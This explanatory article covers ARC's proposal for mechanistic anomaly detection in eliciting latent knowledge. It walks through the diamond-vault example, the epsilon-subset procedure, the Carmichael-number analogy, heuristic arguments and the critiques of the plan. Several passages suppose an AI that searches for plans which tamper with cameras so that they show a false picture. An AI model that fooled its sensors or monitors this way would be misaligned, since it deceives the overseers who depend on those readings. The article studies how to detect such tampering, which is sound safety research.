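The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety nonprofit, has proposed a way to study changing causes without naming each one. The proposal starts from the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which is how to get a model to report what it knows. The main example in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) is a model that predicts what cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. The cameras might show the diamond because it is still there, or because a thief has tampered with them.

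The plan is to explain why the model predicts an undisturbed diamond on a set of trusted training inputs. If it makes the same prediction on a new input, we check whether the same explanation applies. This method detects unusual processing rather than unusual inputs, as an ordinary anomaly detector would, and unusual processing can occur on an input that seems normal.

The simplest case is a circuit that outputs 1 if A or B holds. Suppose that in training the output is almost always 1 because of A. On a new input where only B holds, the output is still 1, but because of B. One of ARC's proposed tests has the same structure. A language model answers "yes" when asked whether at least one of two statements is true, and a successful method would use the activations to tell which statement led to the "yes", without the researcher having to assign either one to a neuron or direction beforehand.

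ARC's procedure breaks the explanation into parts and considers every subset of parts that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the training behavior. It flags a new output as suspicious if any of these subsets fails to account for it. Suppose ε is 1%, A accounts for 99.8% of the training cases where the output is 1, and B accounts for the other 0.2%. A alone is then a sufficient explanation of the training data, so the procedure flags an output due only to B. If A and B both hold, it doesn't flag the output, because A accounts for it.

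The choice of ε can cause false alarms. If 100 different reasons each account for 1% of the training cases, we can leave out any one of them and still explain 99%, so every output counts as suspicious. The method also has to restrict what counts as a part. If a part could be defined to include or exclude individual inputs, then for any given case, some selection of parts would leave it out, much as any algorithm can pass on a small enough group of inputs.

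### Primes and 561

Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, has used a test for prime numbers as a harder example. The test picks a whole number x and checks whether

xⁿ = x (mod n)

which means that xⁿ and x leave the same remainder when divided by n. If n is prime, this holds for every x. But it also holds for every x if n is one of the Carmichael numbers, which are not prime. The smallest is 561 = 3 · 11 · 17.

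It works for 561 because of a coincidence among its factors. If 11 does not divide x, then x¹⁰ leaves remainder 1 when divided by 11. Since 560 is a multiple of 10, x⁵⁶⁰ also leaves remainder 1, so x⁵⁶¹ leaves the same remainder as x. If 11 does divide x, both remainders are 0. The same argument works for 3 and 17, because 560 is also a multiple of 2 and 16. Together, these three cases prove it for 561.

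Most numbers that pass the test are prime, so "n is prime" is usually a good explanation of why a number passes. If we search the passing numbers for one with an extra property that is rare in primes, we may find a Carmichael number instead of a prime. In Christiano's analogy, an AI that searches for plans with good predicted camera images may find one that works by making the cameras show a false picture.

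We can tell the two reasons apart here by looking at an intermediate step. If n is prime, any number whose square leaves remainder 1 when divided by n must itself leave remainder 1 or n − 1. With x = 2 and n = 561, the calculation can go through 2¹⁴⁰, which leaves remainder 67. Since 67² = 4,489 = 8 · 561 + 1, the square of 67 leaves remainder 1, but 67 is neither 1 nor 560, so 561 can't be prime.

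Christiano knew of no case with two clearly different mechanisms and no efficient way to distinguish them. But he put the chance that such mechanisms can be distinguished efficiently in general, in a sense strong enough to rule out tampering, at only about 20%. People knew the simple prime test long before they knew the better ones, so having a mechanism does not guarantee having a way to recognize it.

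### What counts as the normal reason

The proposal depends on a definition of "explanation" that ARC does not have. The leading candidate is a heuristic argument, an estimate that treats quantities as independent until someone points out a connection. If A holds 30% of the time and B 20%, the estimate for "A or B" is 1 − 0.7 · 0.8 = 44%. If we then learn that A and B never occur together, we revise the estimate to 50%. Unlike a proof, a heuristic argument can be wrong, but it may be possible to find one for a network too complicated for proofs.

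One critic called the plan unfalsifiable because it seems to define what a model knows by whatever explanation turns out to work. Christiano replied that the plan could fail at several specific points. There may be no suitable notion of explanation, no way to check whether an explanation applies to a particular input, or no efficient way to find explanations. This answers the charge, but critics still can't test the later steps until someone completes the first.

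Another objection is that the model's normal mechanism may not track what people care about. The model's concept of an object staying in place might match ours throughout training but also apply when a thief cleverly replaces the diamond. The old explanation would then cover the prediction even though the diamond was gone. Christiano replied that an explanation covering both cases does no harm, as long as another explains the training data but not the theft. He also asked for a concrete example in which no such explanation exists, and doubted that such an example was possible. His reply is reasonable as a research strategy, but it depends on the method being able to find the explanation that separates the cases.

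The opposite problem is that a good result can have an unusual cause. If nobody tried to steal the diamond during training, a new and successful defense is an abnormal reason for it to be safe. Similarly, a new cancer drug would cure patients in a way not seen in any training example. ARC suggests using two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate, and finding the first point that the explanations of their readings have in common. After a successful defense, both readings depend on the diamond being safe, whereas a thief who tampers with the sensors has to falsify each reading separately. ARC had not worked out whether this would succeed with realistic explanations.

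By mid-2026, this part of ARC's research was mostly on hold. One of its researchers writes that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone provided serious evidence for it. The group now focuses on estimating a network's average behavior from its weights rather than from sample runs. For one simple type of network with random weights, it has an algorithm that does this more efficiently than sampling. Trained networks have structure that random ones lack, and the same researcher says ARC does not yet fully understand a single nontrivial example of how to use that structure in an estimate.
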